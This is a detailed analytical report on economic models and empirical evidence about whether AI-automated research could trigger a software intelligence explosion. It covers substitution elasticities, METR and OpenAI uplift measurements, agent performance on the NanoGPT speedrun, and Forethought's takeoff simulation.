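| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with sigma because two effects cancel. If coding and other work are complements, people spend fewer hours coding as it gets faster, so an eightfold rise in code implies a very large speed-up per hour, which frees a lot of time for other work. If they are substitutes, people spend more hours coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same rise. The effects cancel almost exactly only when code output rises by a factor close to e², or 7.4. For a much larger or smaller increase, sigma would matter more.

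The table also gives some evidence about sigma. Kwa doubts that Anthropic's researchers code 23 times as fast as before or spend less than 17% of their time coding, so he puts sigma at 0.5 or higher. This is the elasticity between two kinds of human work, not between researchers and compute, so forecasters cannot use it to estimate how much a shortage of chips would matter.

The result is much more sensitive to the other assumptions. If coding used to take 30% of researchers' time instead of half, the uplift with a sigma of 1 falls to 1.9, and if it took 70%, it rises to 4.3. Kwa got the figure of one half by asking people and says he is very unsure of it.

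Lines of code may also have become less valuable. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. If Anthropic's AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the true increase is 4.4-fold. With that figure, a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code less than routine code gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also enjoy producing code that contributes little. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

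An uplift of 2.83 for each researcher is consistent with Anthropic's statement about its overall pace. If labour has a weight of 0.55, a figure Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, that uplift would make research as a whole 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The gap could reflect strong complementarity between coding and the other work needed to turn code into a product, such as design, review and testing, but it doesn't establish it. If coding output rises 2.8-fold and the other work stays the same, a 1.3-fold rise in releases fits a sigma of 0.3 with a weight of one half on coding, or a sigma of 1 with a weight of about a quarter.

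A third possibility is that much of the extra code is poor. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of open-source projects would reject about half of the agent-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's automated tests. Checking and repairing such code takes human time, so counting code overstates both how much useful work gets done and how easily AI can replace people.

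### The pace of a whole laboratory

The most direct evidence on a laboratory's progress comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR tracked the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

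METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and judged that AI caused most of it. But training compute still contributes to the index, so algorithmic progress may have sped up more than 1.9-fold. For example, if half of the earlier rise in scores came from compute and that half continued at the same rate, the other half would have had to speed up 2.8-fold.

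Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The two figures are hard to compare because this one is for people using the newest model, while the other is an average over a year in which most work used older models. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, even a true 12-fold gain would speed up research only about 3.9-fold.

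Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Ruling out training compute as a cause does not by itself rule out larger staffs or more experimental compute.

METR also saw no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further acceleration. This would be some of the best evidence available about sigma, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic's compute was also growing throughout, so the absence of a bottleneck is weak evidence about research on a fixed stock of chips. The same commentary accepts that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest steady progress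 apart from a single jump with Mythos, and only the unreleased models make that interpretation hard to sustain.

### Agents working alone

When AI assists people, it is hard to separate its contribution from theirs. Tests of agents working alone avoid this problem and more closely resemble the automated research that forecasts describe.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports estimates of how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing software to run trained models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research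 tasks*, agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and people sometimes have to correct work that seemed finished.

These rates show what agents can do, but not how much more they would achieve with a larger budget. METR (2026) measured this in July 2026 with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed performance level as quickly as possible on eight chips. Since 2024, contributors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. By April 2026, agents had been credited with four recent records, according to METR (2026).

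METR measures the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together improved speed by 9.8%. Valuing their time at $150 an hour, and with supporting estimates from an AI judge, METR put the cost at about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed.

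Six models then tried to improve a record from March 2026, each spending up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The best model, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The next table shows how much the horizon depends on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
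|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

On the central estimate, Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% after spending $3,300, and most of its remaining budget added very little. For the newer models, each doubling of spending brought roughly the same further gain, so each extra dollar achieved less than the last. Human returns looked steadier, since the cost of a 1% improvement stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Beta was therefore close to 0 over that range. METR doubts that this would hold for long, and the estimate leaves out research that contributors borrowed from elsewhere.

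The agents' work was also uneven in quality. The contest's maintainer would accept changes accounting for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes fitted the contest's target so closely that they would not help anyone train another model.

People and agents used very different amounts of compute. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all of their 25 records, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. To some extent the agents replaced judgement with trial and error, which is possible when a full test takes two minutes. METR attributes part of the expense to its own set-up, which kept 32 chips available to each agent throughout. A laboratory could not afford such a wasteful search when testing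 methods for its largest training runs.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for the diminishing gains. It compares an agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples within its reach and leaves the rest to people. The model predicts that agents will beat people on small budgets and lose on large ones. It also predicts that earlier work by similar agents will reduce an agent's advantage, because they have already taken the same apples, but earlier work by people will not. Two agents are therefore worth less than two people, even if one agent is worth one person.

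From a loose reading of evidence up to March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents could advance an optimisation problem about as far as a month of professional work would. At $150 an hour, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon on NanoGPT corresponds to only 22 hours. The two figures may differ partly because the starting record already included improvements by other agents.

If the model is right, the Jones equation gives too high a return to AI labour. In that equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress if lambda is above 0, but in the model, more copies of an apple-picking agent soon add almost nothing. Progress instead makes a one-time jump with each new generation of AI, and research speeds itself up only if the jumps keep extending the agents' reach fast enough. A similar contest to train an image classifier showed signs of such an extension. Opus 4.8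 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the best existing program and mostly made small adjustments to an older one, while the newer Fable did improve the best one.

Research also involves choosing questions and deciding whether an answer is good enough, which a speed contest does not test. In two case studies from July 2026, agents worked on research questions from AI papers that had not yet been published, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents handled the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents misjudged the standard for publishable work, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs, and failed to abandon dead ends. They also lost track of their instructions and managed their resources badly. A second model had the same problems.

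Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. But the failures suggest that spending more on the same agents would have low returns in open-ended research, because extra copies would share the same poor judgement. Managing resources badly would also worsen a shortage of experimental compute.

### Varying compute and labour

The most direct way to measure sigma is to change the amount of compute while holding labour fixed, or the reverse, and none of these studies does so. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group innovates. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would help show whether useful experiments must grow with the largest runs.

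A randomised experiment could give some teams twice the staff, some twice the compute, and some twice both. If sigma is 1, the joint gain is the product of the separate gains, so if doubling staff multiplies progress by 1.2 and doubling compute multiplies it by 1.25, doubling both should multiply it by 1.5. A larger joint gain would indicate that staff and compute are complements, and a smaller one that they are substitutes.

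Cunningham and colleagues call an experiment of this kind ideal but expensive. They suggest a cheaper version in which AI agents replace the human researchers, so the experimenter can vary labour by running more copies. NanoGPT would be a convenient setting, but the result would come from agents with today's weaknesses working on a task that needs little compute. Ho and Whitfill warn that experiments at the scale of the largest models would need the computing budget of a leading laboratory.

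The cheapest study Cunningham and colleagues propose is a survey asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would have to be implausibly precise to show how far adding researchers alone could raise research input. Suppose managers expect a 1.5-fold gain from doubling both inputs and equal gains from doubling either one alone. If each separate gain is 1.20-fold, sigma is about 0.63, and unlimited researchers could raise research input only 3.3-fold. If each is 1.22-fold, sigma is about 0.90, and the ceiling is above 500-fold. Managers can't distinguish a 20% gain from a 22% gain, so the survey would be more useful for estimating the current weights on researchers and compute.

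In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed all three designs as data they would like to have. Researchers have made more progress on related questions. Patel and Han varied model designs and training data at small scale, which Ho and Whitfill had also recommended. METR's November pilot varied the AI model that people used, but not their compute.

The closest thing to the manager survey is a pair of questions that OpenAI asked its researchers in 2026. To keep their coding agents for three months, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If both losses would do equal damage and sigma is 1, labour's weight, a, satisfies

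a × log(0.6) = (1 − a) × log(0.7)

This gives a weight of 0.41 on labour and 0.59 on compute, the same split as the unadjusted figures for OpenAI's spending on salaries and research compute in 2024. Either loss would then reduce research input by about 19%, so the agents raise it by about 23%. That is far below the gains that staff at AI companies report for their own productivity. The short period in the question may explain part of the difference, since a team that loses its agents for only three months can postpone the work that depends on them most.

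## Forecasting models that use these estimates

Forecasters either pick plausible values of r and sigma or draw them at random from a range. Tom Davidson built an early and influential model of this kind in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023). In the model, companies buy more chips, engineers design better ones and researchers write better software. Together these raise the effective compute of the largest training runs, which lets AI do a larger share of all tasks, including research. Hardware and software have separate values of r, and the substitutability of tasks determines how much the tasks still done by people slow progress.

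Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, and his median estimate was about three years. He had to guess how quickly AI would take over tasks, because AI did very little research in 2023. His later work for Forethought leaves out hardware research and growing investment in order to model software in more detail.

### A simulation of fully automated research

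Forethought's simulation starts on the day an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on the company's stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Software doubles in quality, which means that it improves by as much as having twice as many AI researchers would be worth.
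2. The clock moves forward by the time that doubling took.
3. The length of the next doubling becomes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times that of the last.
4. r falls by a fixed amount, so that it reaches zero when software reaches its physical limits.

Here r is the return to research labour alone, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. The other exponent, p, is lambda multiplied by labour's weight in research. In the central case, this is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Forethought knows of no good evidence about lambda.

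Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shortens this to six to allow for post-training, and then to three because better training also makes AI researchers more capable. If automation makes progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The second takes 97% as long as the first if r is 1.2, 86% as long if r is 3.6, and 137% as long if r is 0.4.

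### The initial speed-up

The eightfold jump is the median of a range from 2 to 32. Some of the evidence for it comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers estimate the total effect | 10 times |
| The same researchers estimate each source of gain separately | 28 times |
| AI researchers estimate how much a loss of compute would slow them | 21 times |
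| *AI 2027*'s list of specific gains, for AI that matches the best programmers | 5 times |
| The same list, for AI that matches the best researchers | 417 times |
| A simple economic model | 15 times |

Forethought chose a median below most of these figures because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easiest improvements. The first three rows are guesses about a situation nobody has experienced, and the fifth describes AI well above the simulation's starting level.

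The economic model discounts extra researchers because they duplicate each other's work, but it counts extra speed in full. Having 30 times as many researchers therefore multiplies effective labour by only 30^0.6, or 7.7. Making them 30 times faster multiplies it by another 30, for a total of 231. With a weight of one half on labour, progress speeds up by the square root of 231, or 15 times.

That last step sets sigma to 1, as does the rest of the simulation. Forethought calls this an important assumption. The next table repeats the calculation with lower values of sigma, which the paper does not do. The table uses Forethought's central values of lambda and beta, and assumes that labour and compute start with equal weights and that experiments do not come to need less compute.

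| sigma | Initial speed-up | Labour's weight after the jump | r after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 times | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 0.83 | 7.5 times | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.71 | 4.3 times | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 0.004 | 0.01 |

With sigma at 0.83, the jump is close to Forethought's median of 8, but progress slows from the first day instead of accelerating. A low sigma reduces both the jump and r, but the simulation draws the two independently, so it produces too few runs in which both are low, unless experiments that need less compute make up for the compute shortage.

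### Results of the simulation

Forethought ran the simulation many times using the Monte Carlo method, drawing the initial speed-up, r, p and the distance to the limits at random from their ranges for each run. It reports the results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. Since it attributes half of that progress to software and half to compute, matching three years of overall progress with software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

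A simpler calculation helps show where the results come from. Suppose the pace jumps by a factor between 2 and 32, with the same probabilities as in the simulation, and then stays constant. Fitting three years of progress into one then requires at least a sixfold jump, which has a probability of 60%.

| Outcome | Forethought's simulation | Constant pace after the jump, no limits |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
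| At least 10 years of progress in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same with and without the feedback loop, because runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly cancel out. Forethought's headline conclusion that three years of progress will probably fit into one therefore depends mainly on the guessed size of the initial jump. The value of r matters far more for the four-month results, which require progress to keep accelerating after the jump.

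Forethought also tested two changes to the simulation. In the first, the company must train each new generation of AI from scratch, so it uses some of its software gains to shorten training instead of improving capabilities, but this hardly changed the results. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. This raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%. Forethought attributes the increase to the higher r and more distant limits it assumed for the earlier starting date.

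It concludes that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

### Guesses and precision

After Forethought published the simulation, one reader objected online that so much formal detail made guesses look precise. The reader expected most people interested in how fast AI might improve to skip the full paper and overestimate the evidence behind its forecast. The objection applied most strongly to the limits of software, which determine how large an intelligence explosion could become.

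Forethought's estimate of those limits depends on many guesses. Part of it comes from multiplying the guessed gains from seven possible improvements on human learning, which gives a total of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. For example, more training data might make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient, better-quality material 3 to 300 times, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100 times. Forethought lowered the top of the total range to 10 orders of magnitude, partly to avoid counting the same gain twice.

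Davidson replied that a precise model makes the reasoning easier to check and lets people enter their own values. He argued that the forecast would have been worse without the simulation, because he would have understood less well what his assumptions implied. He pointed to the paper's many warnings and rounded results, but agreed to add more caveats and to stop describing the paper as a forecast of "exactly" how big an explosion would be.

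Forethought had estimated the limits by asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain and then having others review the answers. Davidson agreed that the uncertainty is far larger than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

The simulation is therefore useful for working out what a given set of beliefs implies, but its percentages are not measured frequencies. Running it thousands of times reduces random error in the calculation but does not correct errors in the input ranges.

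### Testing the loop on today's AI

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already improving research enough to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition for this multiplies three elasticities: the response of research effort to AI capability, the response of capability to better algorithms, and r. They have estimates for the last two, so they calculate how large the first would have to be to meet the condition.

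For r, they use the ratio of growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and so, approximately, do laboratory staff and experimental compute. That gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across AI models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles (about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute). They assume that a proportional improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as the same proportional increase in compute.

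A 1% improvement in algorithms then adds 0.065 points. If each point raised research effort by about 15% (1 / 6.5), that improvement would raise effort by 1%. With r at 1, this is just enough to maintain the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency without more people or chips. If each point raised effort by more than that, growth would accelerate.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so upgrading would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Nobody has measured that effect. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the poll about Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4.

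On these figures, the loop is a little over half as strong as it must be to sustain itself (0.09 × 6.5, or 0.56 before rounding). To reach that threshold, the same 16 points would have had to produce an uplift of nearly 12-fold. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model later claimed about that much, but that model is newer and presumably also scores higher, and three more points would raise the required uplift to almost 19-fold.

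### How far the threshold moves

The conclusion depends on growth rates that nobody knows well. The table shows a sensitivity calculation that Cunningham and colleagues did not publish. It gives the increase in research effort per ECI point that acceleration would require, using

threshold = ln(yearly growth in research input) / (6.5 × ln(yearly growth in efficiency))

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research input doubles each year | Research input triples | Research input grows fivefold |
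|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 12% | 18% | 27% |
| 3 times | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| 10 times | 5% | 7% | 11% |

Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training. If research input triples, that growth rate lowers the threshold to 7%. The estimated response of 9% would then exceed the threshold, and AI progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year instead, the threshold rises to 18%, twice the estimated response.

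But the tenfold figure may not fit the rest of the calculation. At 6.5 points for each unit of log efficiency, it alone would add 15 ECI points a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add another 9 or 10 points. Yet Anthropic took more than a year to gain 16 points. Tenfold efficiency growth is therefore plausible only if compute hardly grew over that period, or if the score rises by less than 6.5 points per log unit. If compute grew fourfold a year and the score rose by 16 points a year, each log unit would add about 4.3 points, and the threshold would return to 11%.

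If research input grew faster, the same algorithmic progress would imply a lower r, which makes acceleration harder. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the cost of inference compute for running AI researchers because they don't know how much laboratories spend on it. This omission could matter, since OpenAI says the share of its research compute going to coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If inference made up an average of 5% of research spending during such a rise, research input would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and the threshold would be 21%. However, the efficiency estimate dates from 2024, before this expansion, which is another reason they left inference out.

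### Uplift for people and uplift for research

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. It also measures only people's work, which is one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of 0.55, a fourfold gain for people raises research effort by 5% per point rather than 9%. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would raise it by about 2% per point.

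However, the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, so it may understate the gain from the most recent improvements. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each point would have raised people's productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold if labour makes up all of research effort. Adjusting for labour's weight would lower the figure to around 10%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

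They also describe a way to estimate the response without asking people about their productivity. If a one-point gain in capability has the same value as increasing the number of AI researchers by a fraction gamma, the response equals gamma times the share of research spending that goes to inference. Work from 2023 on trading training compute for inference compute implies a gamma of 0.15 to 0.3, though the estimate is old and combines studies of different tasks.

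Their threshold is hard to meet across that range. At a gamma of 0.3, inference would have to account for about half of research spending to meet it, and at 0.15, even 100% would fall just short. With r at 1, replacing every researcher with AI might therefore not meet the threshold, because experiments would still take part of the budget. Forethought reaches a more optimistic result partly because it assumes that better training makes AI researchers much more capable.

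### Models that give r a smaller role

*AI 2027* relies less on historical returns to research. It estimates how long people would need to reach each stage of AI without AI assistance, then divides that time by how much AI would speed them up. Its median forecast was eight months from an AI that matches the best programmers to a superintelligent AI researcher. Forethought equates the progress in those eight months to about six years at recent rates, and estimates, very roughly, that its own simulation gives a 20% chance of faster progress.

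In this method, diminishing returns are part of the estimate of how long people would take, and sigma affects the speed-ups. The AI Futures Project interviewed AI researchers, who thought that a tenth of the compute would slow them by 40%, which implies an exponent of only 0.22 on compute in a Cobb-Douglas function. The method's most extreme figure is a 417-fold speed-up. If compute were fixed and the two inputs started with equal weights, that speed-up would require a sigma of about 0.9 or more, unless better researchers also got much more out of each experiment.

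Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) covers the whole economy. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with task automation and semi-endogenous growth, and its investors choose how much to spend. A low r would change GATE's path for software, but even if r were too low for a software intelligence explosion, AI could still speed up growth through investment in more chips. A simulation with fixed chips excludes that possibility. Users can change GATE's assumptions in an online version.

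Whitfill, Snodin and Becker study the opposite case, in which slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. If compute growth fell to twofold and algorithms continued to improve at the same rate, effective compute would grow sixfold. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, effective compute would grow only about 3.5-fold. Because of this added slowdown, slower compute growth delays AI capabilities by years in their forecast.

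In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the model assumes that research effort does not respond to capability, so the feedback loop has zero strength whatever the value of r. Its forecast therefore cannot be compared directly with Forethought's, which assumes full automation from the start.

### A joint assessment in September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan and colleagues, has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They consider a software-driven explosion consistent with the evidence, which they describe as preliminary, mixed and partly indirect. Davidson is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's work.

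They estimate that a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and in one set of tests AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, which could be about ten times too high or too low. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

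One illustration of how progress could accelerate uses the average exponents from Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01. Under full automation and with no shortage of compute, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

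This calculation depends heavily on a lambda above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. That is the opposite of the effect of duplicated work, and it is far above both Forethought's 0.6 and the average of 0.2 in the meta-analysis of patent and country studies. With lambda at 0.6 and r still at 1.39, the 17 months would become about 37. Over that time A would have to rise about a millionfold instead of about 360-fold, which makes it much more likely that software would reach its limits first.

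The paper's timing combines one favourable assumption with a more cautious one, that progress starts at today's pace. With the original exponents, adding Forethought's eightfold initial jump would bring tenfold progress within about two weeks.

The evidence on r is also weaker than the average suggests. The 90% intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that their measures of research input and output are very imperfect.

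Chan and colleagues note that the true r could be lower, because compute was growing when the data were collected, or higher, because most estimates leave out post-training and some of the benefit of more capable researchers. They do not try to add these corrections up.

They have little evidence about the other obstacles. They expect a shortage of data to hold back some fields more than AI research, where agents can test their own changes quickly. They know of no data showing which research tasks will stay hard to automate, and no direct evidence on whether slow processes would limit progress. Training runs, for example, can take three months or more, which would be a serious delay if software doubled every few weeks.

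They accept Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They argue for preparing now because of both the possible consequences and the probability, which they don't quantify. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report a METR study from August 2025 in which the median expert put the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) put it at 8%.

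### When copies of AI are not like extra people

Most of these models apply exponents estimated from human research to AI labour. If Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model is right, this is a mistake, because additional copies of an AI system soon add almost nothing.

Forethought's simulation and the 17-month calculation would change most if that were true, since both turn every improvement in software into more research labour. In the simple economic model, the initial speed-up would fall from 15 to 5.5 if the 30 copies contributed no more than one and only their speed counted. Later gains would have to come from better or faster AI systems rather than more of them.

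Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is less exposed to this problem because it estimates how much research effort each gain in capability adds. However, it still uses a value of r from a period when people did most of the research. An appendix to their paper adds a second loop, in which better algorithms reduce the cost of running AI researchers, and the extra AI labour improves algorithms further. This loop could make progress accelerate even when the main loop is too weak to do so alone, but METR's NanoGPT results suggest that the second loop is currently weak.

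The assumption could also make Forethought's range for r too low. This would happen if falling average talent lowered the returns measured in human research, because copies of one AI system would not have that decline in talent.

### Exponents far outside past data

Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested the Jones equation against growth of a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion would involve much faster growth. Taken literally, the equation implies that unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress immediately, but researchers must solve some problems in sequence, and hardware speed is limited.

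The error grows with the size of the jump in research labour. Multiplying research labour by 900, as Forethought's starting point does, would raise progress 59-fold with a lambda of 0.6 and about 14,000-fold with a lambda of 1.4, before accounting for compute. Little historical data could help determine which figure is closer, because no field has ever expanded so suddenly. A limit on how much research can usefully be done in parallel would reduce the largest estimates first.

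Forecasts of long accelerations are therefore the most vulnerable, especially Forethought's estimate of the chance of ten years of progress in one year. Forethought allows r to fall as software approaches its limits, but keeps p constant and sigma at 1. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is the least affected because it concerns a small improvement to present AI, but for the same reason it cannot show how long an acceleration would last.

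Fixed chips could change the relationship between algorithms and capability too. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms help as long as A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until the laboratory gets more compute, however much better its algorithms become. If AI were close to this case, all forecasts of a software explosion would be far too high, while Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's delays would be closer to the truth. Researchers might avoid the ceiling by turning to methods that work well in small training runs.

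### Growth that is no longer steady

The ratio of growth rates equals r only when growth is steady. If progress is speeding up, the ratio underestimates r, because recent increases in research input have not yet had their full effect on algorithms. It overestimates r if progress is slowing.

Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would change most, since its r of 1 comes directly from that ratio. Suppose efficiency and research input both triple over a year, but the growth rate of efficiency is rising by 20% a year. With a lambda of 0.6, the true r would be about 1.4, and the threshold would fall from 15% to 11%. With a lambda of 1, r would be 1.2 and the threshold 13%. Neither correction alone would bring the threshold down to 9%.

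The paper defends the ratio on the ground that algorithmic progress has been smooth, but does not expect it to hold once AI begins to accelerate research. It leaves measuring returns away from steady growth to future work. The sudden rise in AI labour at OpenAI suggests the problem has already begun, at a time when better measurements of r would be most useful.

Forethought's forecast would change less directly. Its value for r starts from a ratio estimated for computer vision between 2012 and 2022, before AI did much research, so recent acceleration does not distort that ratio. An error in the ratio would still affect r after the later adjustments. *AI 2027* avoids the ratio by estimating the human research time for each stage, but those estimates depend on judgements about research that nobody has done yet.
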